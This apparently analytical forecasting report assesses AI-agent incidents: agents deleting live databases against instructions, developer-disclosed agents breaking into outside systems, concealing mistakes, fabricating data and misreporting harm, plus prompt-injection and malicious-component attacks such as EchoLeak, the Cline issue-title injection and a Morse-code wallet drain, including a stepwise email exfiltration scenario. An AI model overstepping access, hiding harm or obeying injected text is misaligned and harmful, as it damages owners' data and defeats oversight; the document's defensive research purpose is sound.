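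Suppose for the moment that both figures describe the same controls. Emerging Europe puts the share of organisations with an AI-related breach at 21%, or about 126 of the 602. The rest of the table follows by arithmetic:

| | AI-related breach | Other breaches only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacked controls | 116 | 245 | 361 |
| Had controls | 10 | 231 | 241 |
| Total | 126 | 476 | 602 |

On these numbers, 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked controls, compared with 51% of the others. Among organisations without controls, 32% had an AI-related breach, compared with 4% of those with controls. That would be a strong association, with breaches nearly eight times as common among organisations without controls, even though lacking controls was common.

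However, the two figures probably describe different controls. Emerging Europe reports that the "proper" controls in the 92% figure include multifactor authentication and role-based access, which limits each person to what their job requires. The 40% figure covers organisations that applied any access controls to AI models and data. A company with one shared password for its AI system might be counted in the 40% and still lack proper controls.

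The result is very sensitive to this difference. If half of the 241 organisations with some controls had proper ones, the ratio would fall from nearly eight to about three. If only a fifth did, 92% of the whole sample would lack proper controls, and organisations with AI-related breaches would be no different from the rest. The published comparison is compatible with anything from a strong association to none, because it doesn't include how many organisations without an AI-related breach had proper controls.

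Other problems would remain even if the questions matched. A company that has just suffered an AI-related breach is more likely to judge its controls inadequate. A company that hardly uses AI may have neither controls nor anything to attack, which would make controls look less useful than they are. The sample isn't random, and IBM sells access-management products, as Emerging Europe points out.

The 2025 edition reported that 97% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper controls, but it gave no comparable figure for organisations without such a breach. Only 13% of its 600 respondents had such a breach, so the 97% is based on about 78 organisations. The fall from 97% to 92% is too small to show that controls have improved.

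Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) quotes IBM's report as attributing "incidents driven by basic enforcement gaps" to a lack of controls. The survey can't fully support that claim, because missing controls don't start an incident by themselves. An attacker has to log in with a stolen password, plant instructions for the agent to read, or compromise a plug-in, and victims of any of these attacks could be among the 92%. An agent that deletes a database by mistake may also have had more access than it needed.

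Some of the 92% must be access and configuration failures, such as cases in which an attacker used an AI system that required no login, but IBM's figures don't show how many. The finding is a good reason to record weak access controls as an enabling condition in most AI-related breaches, but not to raise the share of break-ins attributed to access and configuration failures above the half to two-thirds that the breach reports suggested.

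## Damage done by agents with no attacker involved

An agent can do serious damage while carrying out an ordinary task for its rightful owner. Estimates based on security breaches leave out this damage, so a forecast needs separate evidence on how often it happens and whether it is becoming more common.

### How an unprompted harmful action happens

Many of the well-documented cases follow a similar course:

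1. The agent meets an obstacle, or an instruction that it could interpret in more than one way.
2. It acts on a wrong explanation or takes a shortcut past the obstacle.
3. It holds a credential that permits the harmful step.
4. Nothing outside the model checks the step before it takes effect, and the step is hard to reverse.
5. The owner finds out too late to limit the damage.

The deletion of SaaStr's database in July 2025 illustrates the first four steps. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, was building an application by instructing Replit's agent in a chat, and he posted publicly about the episode as it unfolded. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. After some of its database queries came back empty, it ran a command that deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. When Lemkin asked why, the agent replied that it had "panicked"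 at the empty results. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can make up a plausible explanation of its behaviour afterwards. However, the order of events is consistent with a wrong inference about an obstacle.

The freeze on changes existed only as text in the conversation. The agent had write access to the live database, and Replit's software did not require approval before running the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and live databases. That change addresses the third step and would help even if the model kept ignoring instructions.

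SaaStr was lucky at the fifth step. Lemkin noticed the loss quickly and restored the data, even though the agent had told him he couldn't.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security company Cyera, describes a worse loss at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent that was supposed to be working in PocketOS's test environment ran into a credential problem and sent a command that deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old copy, so some data was permanently lost. The two incidents began in much the same way, and most of the difference in loss came from whether a recent copy survived. A forecaster therefore can't assume that losses will fall in proportion to the number of mistakes.

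### Cyera's 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records dated from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources were the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), safety research, the security press and online threads about failures in live systems. They used a language model to clean, filter and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Cyera sells data-security products, including one for controlling agents, so it benefits if customers worry about this kind of failure.

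The study does not give shares by cause. It concludes in general terms that most of the failures came from agents putting completion of the task ahead of the organisation's security, and it sorts cases by what happened:

| Type of impact | Cases | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of data or code | 65 | 30% |
| Missing or bypassed access limits | 59 | 27% |
| Disruption of services or physical systems | 30 | 14% |
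| Unnoticed corruption of data or results | 23 | 11% |
| Exposure of data or secrets | 22 | 10% |
| Money lost or wasted | 19 | 9% |

The groups add up to 218, which is more than the 188 cases without an attacker but fewer than the 344 verified cases. Some cases may appear in two groups or come from outside the 188. If all 65 deletions are among the 188, they make up 35% of those cases. Deletion is the largest group either way, though it is also the easiest kind of damage to notice.

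The share of agent incidents with no attacker may be higher than 55% (188 of 344), because some of the other 156 cases may also have had no attacker but caused no direct harm.

Some of the cases also fall outside the class as this forecast defines it. The study counts a publicly accessible database behind an AI customer-service system at Sears Home Services, which exposed 3.7 million records. If outsiders accessed it, the case is an access and configuration failure. The disruption group includes stalled robotaxis. A coding agent moved about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked cryptocurrency between two wallets belonging to the same user, which exceeded the instruction but was not in itself a loss. Several cases each rest on one user's complaint in a product's public bug tracker. The study also lists three separate incidents of runaway agents with bills of exactly $47,000, which might well be the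 same story retold.

Two other collections confirm that this happens, but they don't establish how often. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a group that evaluates advanced models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and tried to conceal something. The OECD's July 2026 entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, covers reports by multiple developers that a released model had deleted their files and databases without authorisation.

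### What surveys of companies count

Halamish and Tokarev believe that organisations hide or never notice many incidents, especially leaked secrets. Surveys can capture incidents that nobody made public. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the results.

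The 65% in that title seems to include near misses. In the same survey, 29% of respondents reported a measurable impact on their organisation, and 35.6% had caught a near miss before it did material harm. Those two figures add up to 64.6%, so more than half of the companies in the headline figure appear to have suffered no material harm.

Even 29% is a lot, because it comes to about 59 organisations in one survey, while the Agent Incident Registry found 81 cases of real harm by generative agents worldwide. Either public records must miss most of the incidents respondents have in mind, or "measurable impact" must include events too small for anyone to publish, and probably both are true.

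The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran two other surveys with different questions, one for the security company Zenity and one with the company Token Security. Kiteworks' *AI Agents* summarises the second.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EMA for Cequence | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 65% |
| EMA for Cequence | Measurable impact from such behaviour | 29% |
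| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | An agent exceeded its intended permissions | 53% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security | A cybersecurity incident caused by agents in the past year | 65% |

The two 65% figures match by coincidence, since one includes near misses and the other counts incidents. The two surveys by the same association differ by 18 points on similarly worded questions. All three sponsors are security companies. An agent acts out of scope when it opens a file it didn't need, which hurts no one, and also when it obeys a criminal's hidden instructions, so these surveys mix mistakes with attacks and can't be used to divide harm between them.

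There is also a purely arithmetical reason why most firms can truthfully answer yes while the behaviour stays rare. If each run has the same independent chance *p* of an out-of-scope action, then

chance of at least one in *n* runs = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A survey of whether firms have ever had an incident can't distinguish a few incidents from hundreds, and the share answering yes tends to rise as firms use more agents. A firm with 10,000 runs and a one in 10,000 chance of an incident per run has a 63% chance of at least one incident. If the rate per run fell tenfold while the number of runs grew tenfold, that chance would still be 63%.

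Only 32.2% of EMA's respondents could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, and 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the previous 30 days. Seven organisations said they most often first heard of out-of-scope actions from a customer or partner. Companies like these probably have incidents they don't know about and so couldn't report in a survey.

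### The 2026 disclosures by AI developers

AI developers have better logs than most companies, and in 2026 several of them disclosed that their agents had acted far outside their authorised scope. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own agents, one of which had gone undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had breached an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test.

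The Hugging Face case was the most serious. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and collected credentials. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

OpenAI then began publishing reports on less serious cases, starting with six on 16 September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that concealed mistakes, searched for exposed credentials and uploaded files to public websites. One fabricated earnings data when it could not find the real figures. The list had reached 19 by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The additions included an agent that downloaded 24 years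 of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission and another that spent cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it.

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). A notice does not prove a breach, because OpenAI also sends one when it can't tell whether the information was meant to be public, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). At that point OpenAI had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. This figure isn't comparable with the count of nineteen, because one pattern of behaviour can affect many organisations, so a forecast question about "incidents" has to specify which count it uses.

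These cases arose mainly in training and evaluation, so the forecast excludes them, but they do provide evidence about blocked tasks. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. If deployed agents behave at all similarly, the risk of this kind of damage depends on how many runs get stuck, and a company that connects agents to unreliable systems will have more trouble than you would expect from its total usage.

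The other contribution is evidence that problems were discovered late. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the alert that led to the full investigation came on 19 July. The four incidents published in October had all happened in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. Outsiders found some cases first. OpenAI did not acknowledge that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards until after a Reuters investigation (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Independent researchers then found traces on 12 more websites (Fortune, 2026).

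OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records to find the rest, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few companies that only use agents could do that, so similar overreach by deployed agents would be more likely to go undetected unless it broke something.

Readers also can't compare developers by their incident totals. Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI's reporting scheme is voluntary, so a company that searches hard and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither. According to OpenAI, two of 19 events in tests by the UK AI Security Institute involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another developer's. Readers can't rank the two developers from that split without knowing how many test runs each one's models had.

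### Human error, insider misuse and software outages

Ordinary breach reports are a weak precedent for this kind of damage, since Verizon's data contains almost no accidental destruction. Lists of agent risks don't fill the gap, because they tend to assume an attacker. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* notes that a list from the security organisation OWASP mentions the Replit deletion but treats such incidents as edge cases in a scheme built around adversaries.

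Three older kinds of failure resemble unprompted harmful action, and each one misses something important:

| Reference class | What it shares with agents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | A trusted worker misunderstands a task and uses valid access to do the wrong thing | Machine speed, and many copies with the same weakness |
| Insider misuse | Someone with valid access knowingly goes beyond what the employer allowed | Agents have no grudge and no plan to sell the data, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter them |
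| Software outages | An automated change reaches live systems before anyone can stop it | Agents choose new actions, so testing one run does not show what the next will do |

Schuett (2026) favours the second comparison in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, partly because agents can operate with legitimate credentials. The comparison describes well how an agent looks to a monitoring system, but it is a poor source of base rates. An employee who steals data usually picks something valuable and hides the theft, while an agent may destroy anything that blocks its task, regardless of its value.

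Human error is probably the closest match for how these incidents start, and outages are probably the closest match for how large they get. The PocketOS agent made roughly the mistake an engineer makes by typing a command into the wrong window. But a faulty model update could cause that mistake at many companies at once, much as CrowdStrike's faulty security update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

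The 31% to 40% from the Agent Incident Registry is still the better starting point for estimating this class's share of incidents, because neither comparison gives a figure that applies to agents. But the comparisons are a reason to allow for a year in which one shared fault causes most of the damage.

### A falling rate and rising use

Whether such incidents become more common depends on two trends that pull in opposite directions:

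incidents next year ÷ incidents this year = growth in runs ÷ fall in the rate per run

Anthropic's November 2026 tests, reported by Help Net Security, suggest that the rate of unauthorized access by agents is falling fast. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. If this drop carried over fully to real work, incidents would rise only if use grew more than about 12.6 times. With fivefold growth in use, they would still fall by about 60%.

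The fall in real work will almost certainly be smaller, partly because not all companies switch to the newest model. If a tenth of runs stayed on the older one, the average rate would be 0.1 × 39% + 0.9 × 3.1%, or 6.7%, which is a 5.8-fold fall. With a third of runs on the older model, the fall would be only 2.6-fold. Some of the improvement may also have reached users already. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 3.3% in the same tests, so a customer who moved from it to Mythos 5.2 would see almost no change in the rate.

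Longer runs also offset the improvement. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of overreaching at each step and takes 20 steps per run. About 9.5% of its runs will go wrong. If the chance per step falls by a factor of 12.6 but the new model handles jobs of 200 steps, about 7.6% of runs will still go wrong.

A test built to tempt a model will exaggerate how often it misbehaves in real use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it added the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Tests can also understate misbehaviour if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 more often expressed this suspicion than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

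These errors would leave the ratio of 12.6 sound only if they affected both models equally. A difference in how readily the models suspect they are being tested would distort it. The test also counts the use of off-limits credentials or files, which is a different kind of failure from deleting a database. A model could become much better at respecting such limits without getting any better at noticing that it is connected to the wrong server.

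The record so far gives no sign that the falling rate is reducing the number of cases. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, or about 2.5 a month, but the number rose sharply from December. If the 188 cases include those 27, the following six months could have averaged as many as 27 a month. Halamish and Tokarev attribute the increase to the spread of coding agents. Greater press interest and more users filing public complaints probably explain part of it, and the data ends before the newest models came out.

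Because older models stay in use for so long, a two- to sixfold fall in the real rate over the coming year is easier to defend as a forecast than a 12.6-fold fall. Incidents would then rise if use grew more than sixfold and fall if use less than doubled. For growth between two and six times, the evidence does not show whether incidents would rise or fall.

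## Hijacked instructions and malicious components

The deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS happened without an attacker. An outsider can cause the same damage, or steal data, by writing text that an agent reads or publishing a component that someone installs for the agent. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks many times, but few recorded real-world losses involve hijacked agents. A forecaster has to judge whether hijackings are rare or often go undetected or unreported.

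### Why text can act as an order

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the email the agent has just opened as one sequence of text, and it works out its next step from the whole sequence. Developers label which part came from whom and train models to ignore orders in outside material, but this training only makes the model less likely to obey them. Databases once had a similar weakness, because a name typed into a web form could contain a command. Programmers largely fixed this by sending commands and data separately, but a language model has no separate channel for commands. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this isn't a technical problem that one solves and moves on from.

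Cline, which makes a popular coding agent, had this weakness in its system for sorting GitHub issues, the reports that users file. The system started Claude Code whenever anyone opened an issue (Willison, 2026, *Clinejection*). Claude Code could run shell commands, and its instructions included the issue's title. A stranger could therefore write a title that looked like an error message followed by a request to install a particular package, and Claude Code would read it as part of its instructions.

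### How private data gets out

To leak data, a hijacked agent needs access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can write, and a way to send something out. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that answers questions about a user's mail can easily have all three, and a theft might then go like this:

1. The attacker sends the user an email with text telling any assistant to find a certain piece of private data and add it to the end of a web address.
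2. Days later, the user asks the assistant an ordinary question, and the assistant retrieves that email along with others.
3. The assistant obeys the text and writes an answer containing the address, with the private data attached.
4. The user clicks the link, or the app loads the address by itself to display an image. Either way, the request delivers the data to the attacker's server.

Removing any one of the three ingredients prevents this leak, but it doesn't prevent every hijacking. If an agent can delete files or send money, an attacker only has to get it to read malicious instructions to cause harm.

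### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an attack of this type on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office documents and mail. The security firm Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The CVE came out in June, and that month Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* described the fix as complete. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, the attack needed only one crafted email. It got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and a step that removes links, and the victim didn't have to click on anything.

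No one has documented a loss from the Microsoft Copilot vulnerability CVE-2025-32711. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker obtained customers' data. In the public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), CISA rates the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment three days after the CVE appeared, so it shows only that the agency knew of no attacks at the time. Microsoft's denial is better evidence because Microsoft ran the service and could check its logs, though it also had an interest in reporting that no data was taken.

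Researchers keep producing similar demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Anyone forecasting from the number of successful demonstrations would rank hijacking far above every other class of failure.

### Attacks with real victims

The attack on Cline is the best documented. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown person hijacked Cline's issue-sorting agent, then used a file store shared by Cline's automated jobs to obtain the credentials for publishing its software. On 17 February 2026, the attacker released an altered version of Cline's command-line program on npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw without asking for it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026)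 reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours.

The 4,000 downloads are ordinary traffic for the program, which normally had around 90,000 a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours. Some may have come from automated systems that install the same package repeatedly, so the number of downloads isn't the number of victims. OpenClaw isn't malicious, and the altered version of the program did not start OpenClaw's background service. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, who considered the overall impact low. Cline found no evidence that users' data had leaked.

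Under the trigger rule, this incident counts as instruction hijacking because it started with an issue title, even though it reached developers as a tampered package. It appears to be one of the two responsible disclosures, out of 199 in the Agent Incident Registry, that involved actual harm, so counting only "in the wild" records would miss it.

In May 2026, an attacker used prompt injection to take cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to the chatbot Grok. The trading bot Bankrbot gives a wallet to every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. The attacker sent Grok's wallet a membership token that allowed larger transfers, then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message. The translation was a payment instruction, and Bankrbot carried it out. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the 3 billion tokens transferred at $150,000 to $200,000.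 The company behind Bankrbot confirmed that prompt injection was the cause, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* reports that about 80% of the funds came back after someone identified and contacted the attacker. That would leave a loss of $30,000 to $40,000.

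A much larger case may not belong in this class. At the end of May 2026, instructions spread on Telegram for getting Meta's AI support assistant to reset other people's Instagram passwords. The assistant would add the attacker's email address to the victim's account. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that intruders defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force figure. Roth reports in *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot* that Meta told the state of Maine hackers had probably taken over 20,225 accounts.

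The company attributes the takeovers to a programming bug. If that is right, the case counts as a software flaw, because the attackers openly asked for a routine service and the bug let them have it for accounts they didn't own. An analyst who thinks the assistant should have recognised the trick could call it instruction hijacking instead. Reclassifying the case would add about five times as many affected accounts to the class as the Cline attack had downloads.

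### Injections on the open web

Injected text is also spreading on ordinary websites. Google searched for familiar phrases such as "ignore … instructions" in an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month. It used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, then checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. A few tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but these were crude and looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

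The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year, but Google gives no counts, and if the starting number was small, the increase could amount to only a few injections. The scan also had large gaps. The archive leaves out private email and most social media, so it wouldn't have included EchoLeak or the message to Grok. A search for common English phrases also wouldn't find an instruction in Morse code.

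Security companies have found more purposeful attempts. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, documented 22 techniques on live pages, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. One was used to try to get a prohibited advertisement past an AI reviewer. Mascellino's (2026) *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that in July the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

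Companies as well as criminals inject prompts into AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud said in December it would stop using an anti-abuse measure that sent agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. All of these are attempts, and forecasting harm also requires knowing how often they work.

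### How often injections succeed

Wang and colleagues provide the most useful independent figures. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents as 108 offline tests, and five models attempted each test three times. Nearly every test had a control version without the hazard, such as one that replaced the injected text with neutral text of the same length. A program then checked whether harm had occurred, without relying on the agent's account. The table gives the share of sessions that ended in harm.

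| Model | Injected instructions | Malicious component | No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 49% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 62% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 62% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 67% | 29% |

The choice of model matters more for injected instructions than for the other two kinds of test. Newer models may do better. Across 63 tests of all kinds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five older models.

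The injection rates in the table come almost entirely from tests that don't rebuild a published exploit. Twelve tests did rebuild one, including EchoLeak, and only 2 of their 180 sessions caused harm. The injected text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with usable logs, which suggests a success rate of nearly 2% when it did. Five of the eight exploits that Wang and colleagues retried with adjustments worked on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, so most of these attacks were workable when researchers published them.

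Both figures could be too low for a determined attacker, because the tests used fixed text and a person can rewrite an attempt that fails. Microsoft's red team, which adapts its attacks as it goes, found injection through outside content to be its most reliable way in. But the tests put a hazard in every session, and most real sessions contain no injection, so a 28% success rate doesn't mean that attackers hijack 28% of real sessions.

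### From one attempt to many

Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated runs. With *p* at 2%, that chance is 18% for ten attempts and 87% for 100. The test results don't rule out a 2% rate even for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because 0 harmful sessions out of 138 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.7%.

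Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, since the attacker needs only one success. This is a good argument about a single valuable target under sustained attack, but it is less persuasive for a forecast of total harm. Across all targets, the expected number of successes is the number of attempts times the chance that each one succeeds. A filter that cuts that chance a hundredfold also cuts the expected number of hijackings a hundredfold, unless attackers respond by making more attempts.

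Real attempts aren't independent either. If the 100 attempts are ten different texts sent ten times each, and the copies of each text either all succeed or all fail, there are effectively only ten attempts, and the chance of at least one success is 18% rather than 87%. The results from Wang and colleagues fit this pattern. Eleven of their 12 prompt-injection tests never worked on any of the five models, so both harmful sessions seem to have come from the same exploit, and repeating the other tests would probably have achieved little.

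Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of successful test attacks may be one attack repeated thousands of times. In the research Zorz reports, training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A text that works against one copy of an agent will probably work against thousands of other copies, so a class of failure with few successful attacks could still cause a lot of harm in a single year.

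### Malicious skills, packages and tool servers

In a supply-chain compromise, someone installs the attacker's component because they think it is useful, and the agent treats it as one of its own tools. The attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to read a page containing the attacker's instructions. This is why the figures in the table's malicious-component column are so high. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer in all three sessions of one test, and in another test it sent mail through a server that secretly copied every message to another recipient.

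Those figures partly measure the component and not the model's judgment. In two of the tests, the malicious mail server copied everything that passed through it, so any agent that sent an email caused harm. The rates also assume that the component is already installed. The number of incidents depends on how many agents install a bad component in the first place:

incidents = agents × share that install a malicious component × share of those that cause harm

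As an example with invented numbers, if one in 1,000 agents installs a malicious component and 60% of those installations cause harm, a million agents would produce 600 incidents. Prompt injections that succeed 2% of the time would also produce 600 incidents if those agents encountered 30,000 injections in total.

There is no public estimate of the share of agents that install a malicious component. The largest known collection of such components was in the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, which are add-ons that let the agent do new tasks. Microsoft counts 336 malicious plugins there, including programs that posed as trading bots and stole credentials. This count doesn't measure installations. A few popular plugins may account for most of the harm, and many may have had no users.

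A component can also become malicious after users have approved it. The postmark-mcp package did so after 15 clean releases, so inspecting an early version gave users no protection. Wang and colleagues tested a tool whose description changes after approval. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the software recognised the approved tool only by its name, and in none of 16 when it compared a fingerprint of the description at every call.

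Neither method is new. In 2018, a volunteer took over the popular JavaScript package event-stream from its author and added code designed to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet app. The altered Cline release also worked like older package attacks, since an ordinary installation script carried out the attack and nobody had to deceive a model on the developers' machines. The Trivy compromise listed among LiteLLM's flaws also follows a familiar pattern. Because these attacks use the same stores and exploit the same habits of trust as earlier ones, the record of package attacks is a better guide to this class than studies of prompt injection.

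A malicious component for an agent may contain only written instructions, which a scanner looking for harmful code would miss. Agents also tend to hold useful credentials, such as access to a mailbox, so a component may be able to steal something valuable as soon as someone installs it.

In both old and new attacks, the damage depends heavily on what the attacker chooses to deliver. The person who broke into Cline's release process delivered a harmless program. A credential stealer sent the same way would have been downloaded the same 4,000 times, and the case would probably rank among the worst agent incidents on record.

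### Why loss records contain so few hijackings

Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues collected, only 2 were prompt injections. Victims may not notice hijackings or recognise them as such, or attackers may rarely attempt them because stolen passwords and exposed servers are easier to use.

One reason to suspect that some hijackings go undetected is that injections often disclose data, which owners notice less easily than lost data. Of the 76 injections that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 44 disclosed data and 27 changed something without authorization, whereas the real-world incidents include 32 cases of lost data and only 10 of disclosure.

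The agent's own report may not disclose the harm. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. An injection can also plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, and Microsoft found that a single successful injection of this kind carries over into later sessions. The log of the original message may no longer exist by the time the damage occurs.

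Tracing harm to an injected instruction takes work even after someone notices the harm. The independent investigation *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* tied the theft at Cline to the injected issue, and found that the attacker had copied a security researcher's test before the researcher was ready to publish it. Outsiders could investigate because Cline's issues are public, but they would have nothing to examine if the same thing happened to an assistant inside a company's mail system.

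Poor detection doesn't explain everything, though. If real hijackings had the same mix of effects as the demonstrated ones, there would be about 27 visible changes for every 44 quiet thefts, and the visible ones should appear in the records. They could be mislabeled, since a hijacked deletion looks like a mistake if nobody kept the text that caused it. But for hijacking to be the leading cause, about half of the 62 incidents recorded as having no attacker would have to be mislabeled hijackings. That seems unlikely, because an ordinary explanation is enough for many of them. In the rebuilt Replit case, for example, agents wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with no injected text.

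Google's scan also supports the second explanation. If criminals were making good money from injected web pages, the archive should contain more than pranks and crude experiments. Google says that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that injection used to be difficult and unreliable. It expects this to change as agents become more capable, and there are signs that it already is. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed criminal forums now advertise injection tools, including some that use calendar invitations. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) adds that the sellers offer these tools by subscription. The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but they don't show whether buyers have used the tools successfully.

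Expert rankings of danger can't settle which failures will cause the most harm. The security company Adversa ranked prompt injection first among 25 weaknesses in systems that use MCP, according to SecurityWeek's *Top 25 MCP Vulnerabilities Reveal How AI Agents Can Be Exploited*. Adversa's formula weights potential impact at 40%, ease of exploitation at 30%, prevalence at 20% and difficulty of repair at 10%, and doesn't include recorded losses.

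A better test would use canaries, which are fake credentials that raise an alarm when someone tries them. Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique web address and canary credentials. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that outsiders visited the addresses and used the credentials. So people do steal data from AI services without the owners noticing. But Dragos attributes this to compromised providers, companies that resell access to models, and poor handling of data, none of which is prompt injection.

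The same method could measure hijacking directly. Researchers would place canaries in several thousand mailboxes that an agent reads and in a matched set that no agent reads. If thieves used many more canaries from the agent-read mailboxes, and the agents' logs showed injected text beforehand, hijacking would be common and largely unrecorded. If nobody used a canary from 5,000 agent-read mailboxes in a year, the true annual rate of theft would probably be below 0.06% per mailbox, not counting cases where the thief never tried the credentials. AI companies could also search a random sample of stored sessions for instructions in outside text that the agent then followed.

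Until someone runs such a test, it is sensible to assume that hijackings are under-recorded, but not by enough to make them the leading cause. If five happen for every one recorded, and the other counts are complete, their share of incidents rises from 3% of the recorded 72 to about 12%. If ten happen for every one recorded, their share is 22%. There would have to be 31 for every one recorded to equal the 62 cases with no attacker.

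## From number of incidents to amount of harm

The shares so far are shares of incidents, and a class with few incidents can still do the most harm. With 10 hijackings for every 62 unprompted harmful actions, hijackings do more total harm if their average loss is more than 6.2 times as large. That is easily possible, because some breaches cost thousands of times as much as others. But the average loss for each class is much harder to estimate than the number of incidents.

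### How uneven the losses are

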